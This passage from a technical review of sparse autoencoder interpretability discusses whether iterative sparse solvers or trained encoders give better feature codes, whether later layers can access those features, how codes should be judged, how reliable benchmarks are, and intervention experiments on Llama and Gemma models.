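Changing the objective may therefore help more than solving it better. The usual objective penalizes p and c separately, although the presence of c implies p. Mencattini and colleagues studied a similar mismatch in vision models, where neighbouring image patches often show the same thing but the objective treats their codes as independent. They added terms that favour agreement between neighbours, which improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. On a real vision model, the added terms made features more interpretable but reconstruction somewhat worse. The method still used a trained encoder, so the gain did not come from solving for each code separately.

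### Features that the network cannot read

Bricken and colleagues chose a single-pass encoder partly because it could handle billions of activations. They also worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features that the model itself cannot access. Exact sparse recovery is NP-hard, and a neural network is certainly not solving it. A sparse autoencoder is built much like a language model's own feedforward layers, so it should be about as good as they are at extracting features.

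NP-hardness is the weaker part of this argument, because FISTA and matching pursuit do not solve the exact problem either. Depth matters more, because a solver may take 100 sequential steps, each using the whole dictionary, while a model has only its remaining layers. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer, which has no later feedforward layer to do any explaining away.

In the parent and child example, a later layer that takes the inner product of the activation with p gets 1 whether or not c is present. The layer can therefore use the parent feature even on inputs where the sparsest code leaves it out.

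O'Neill and colleagues reply that a single-layer encoder is "overly restrictive", because a transformer's activations result from many rounds of attention and feedforward computation. But those rounds come before the activation, and the objection is about what comes after it. The reply is more convincing when applied to the layers after the activation. In the four-vector example, no single projection with a cut-off could detect d3, but two rounds of ReLU could. Gemma-2-2B has about a dozen layers after layer 12, so it could compute some features that a single-pass encoder misses, though this doesn't show that it does. O'Neill and colleagues also trained a deeper encoder that scored highly on interpretability. Its scores show that people can make sense of its features, but they don't establish that GPT-2 uses them.

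A network may also not need to recover the code. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) points out that most research on superposition concerns how models store features. Much less is known about how models compute with them. Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network can compute absolute values while its features remain in superposition. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trains a layer of 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse inputs. When trained with a loss that heavily penalizes large errors, the network appears to compute all 100. It gives each input its own pattern of neurons and decodes the result with one fixed linear map, with some interference.

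This network had only one hidden layer, so it could not have run an iterative method. The experiment gives the objection some support by showing that useful computation does not require explaining away, but it can't show what deeper models do.

Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind calls the concern important but considers it much less serious for a solver that uses an existing autoencoder's dictionary, since the solver then cannot introduce new directions. Smith also looked at a few features by hand and saw no obvious difference in interpretability between the solver's activations and the encoder's. But the solver can still choose a misleading set of active directions from a fixed dictionary, as it does in the example above, where p, c and m are all in the dictionary.

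Training the dictionary with a solver does not protect against learning features that the model cannot access. Matching pursuit works on the residual, which lets it extract features embedded nonlinearly in the activation. *From Flat to Hierarchical* presents this as an advantage, but Bricken and colleagues feared that a model could not access such features.

### What counts as a correct code

Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of what a code should describe. If the aim is to explain how an activation arose, and earlier layers added d1 and d2 to it, then the correct account is d1 + d2, even if no later layer can separate them. If the aim is to explain what the model does next, the correct account contains whatever the later layers respond to. The two accounts can differ, and researchers test them differently.

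| What the code should describe | Evidence | Why the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The activation, as compactly as possible | Reconstruction error at a given L0 | The wrong features can reconstruct it perfectly |
| The features that produced the activation | Recovery of known features | The true features are known only in synthetic data |
| The information the activation contains | Probing | The model may not use that information |
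| The features that affect the output | Intervention | The effect depends on the strength of the change, and several features may have the same effect |

Bricken and colleagues ask that people be able to describe when each feature is active, that its effects on later layers fit that description, and that the features together account for much of what the layer does. An exact code with a small error might meet only the last of these requirements.

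A feature can also pass one causal test and fail another. Bal's toy model stored some features as pairs of opposite directions. For five of these pairs, removing a dictionary vector's activation had no effect. Adding the same vector still steered the output in a specific way, so these vectors were good for controlling a feature even though they were useless for monitoring it.

Small differences in SAEBench scores are weak evidence for or against a solver. Chanin audited the benchmark's measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found that two of them should not be used to evaluate autoencoders. The others gave noisier results when repeated on the same autoencoder than users might expect.

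### Intervening with different codes

In *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether the choice of code changes the result of an intervention. They used pairs of sentences that call for different next words, such as "is" and "are". They took the difference between the two sentences' codes on a fixed group of features, used the dictionary to convert this difference to a vector, and added that vector to the activations of one sentence. They checked whether the model switched to the other sentence's next word.

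Zhang, Liu and colleagues compared the encoder's codes with versions whose coefficients they had refitted by nonnegative least squares. On 304 new inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder's codes produced 175 switches. When the refitted changes were scaled to the same total length as the encoder's, 11 of these switches disappeared and one new switch appeared. When each change was instead scaled to alter the model's output distribution as much as the encoder's did, every decision matched, so most of the disagreement between these codes came from the strength of the changes.

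The refits could use only features the encoder had already activated, so they tested the coefficient part of the amortisation gap but not whether a solver selects better features.

A harder test on Gemma-2-9B used codes built to disagree with the encoder's. These codes used only the encoder's active features, reconstructed the activations at least as well, and produced changes of the same length at every token. Their effects still differed from the encoder's by 0.752 logits on average and led to a different decision on 77 of 478 inputs. Matching the change in the output distribution reduced the difference to 0.028 logits and the disagreements to 8. Reconstruction error therefore does not determine what an intervention will do. The experiment does not show which code is right, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues warn against treating agreement with the encoder as a test of faithfulness.

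A more decisive test would use tokens for which the encoder's code and the solver's code differ in which features are active. For the word "short", a researcher could remove the activation's component along the parent direction p and ask the model for the word's first letter. If the answer changed, the model would be relying on a direction that the sparsest code omits.

The result might still be ambiguous when features are closely related. *HiPACE* reports interventions on Pythia-160m in which adding a parent direction made the parent category more likely in the output, and adding a child direction had the same median effect. Such an intervention can show that a family of features affects the model's output without showing which member of the family the model uses.
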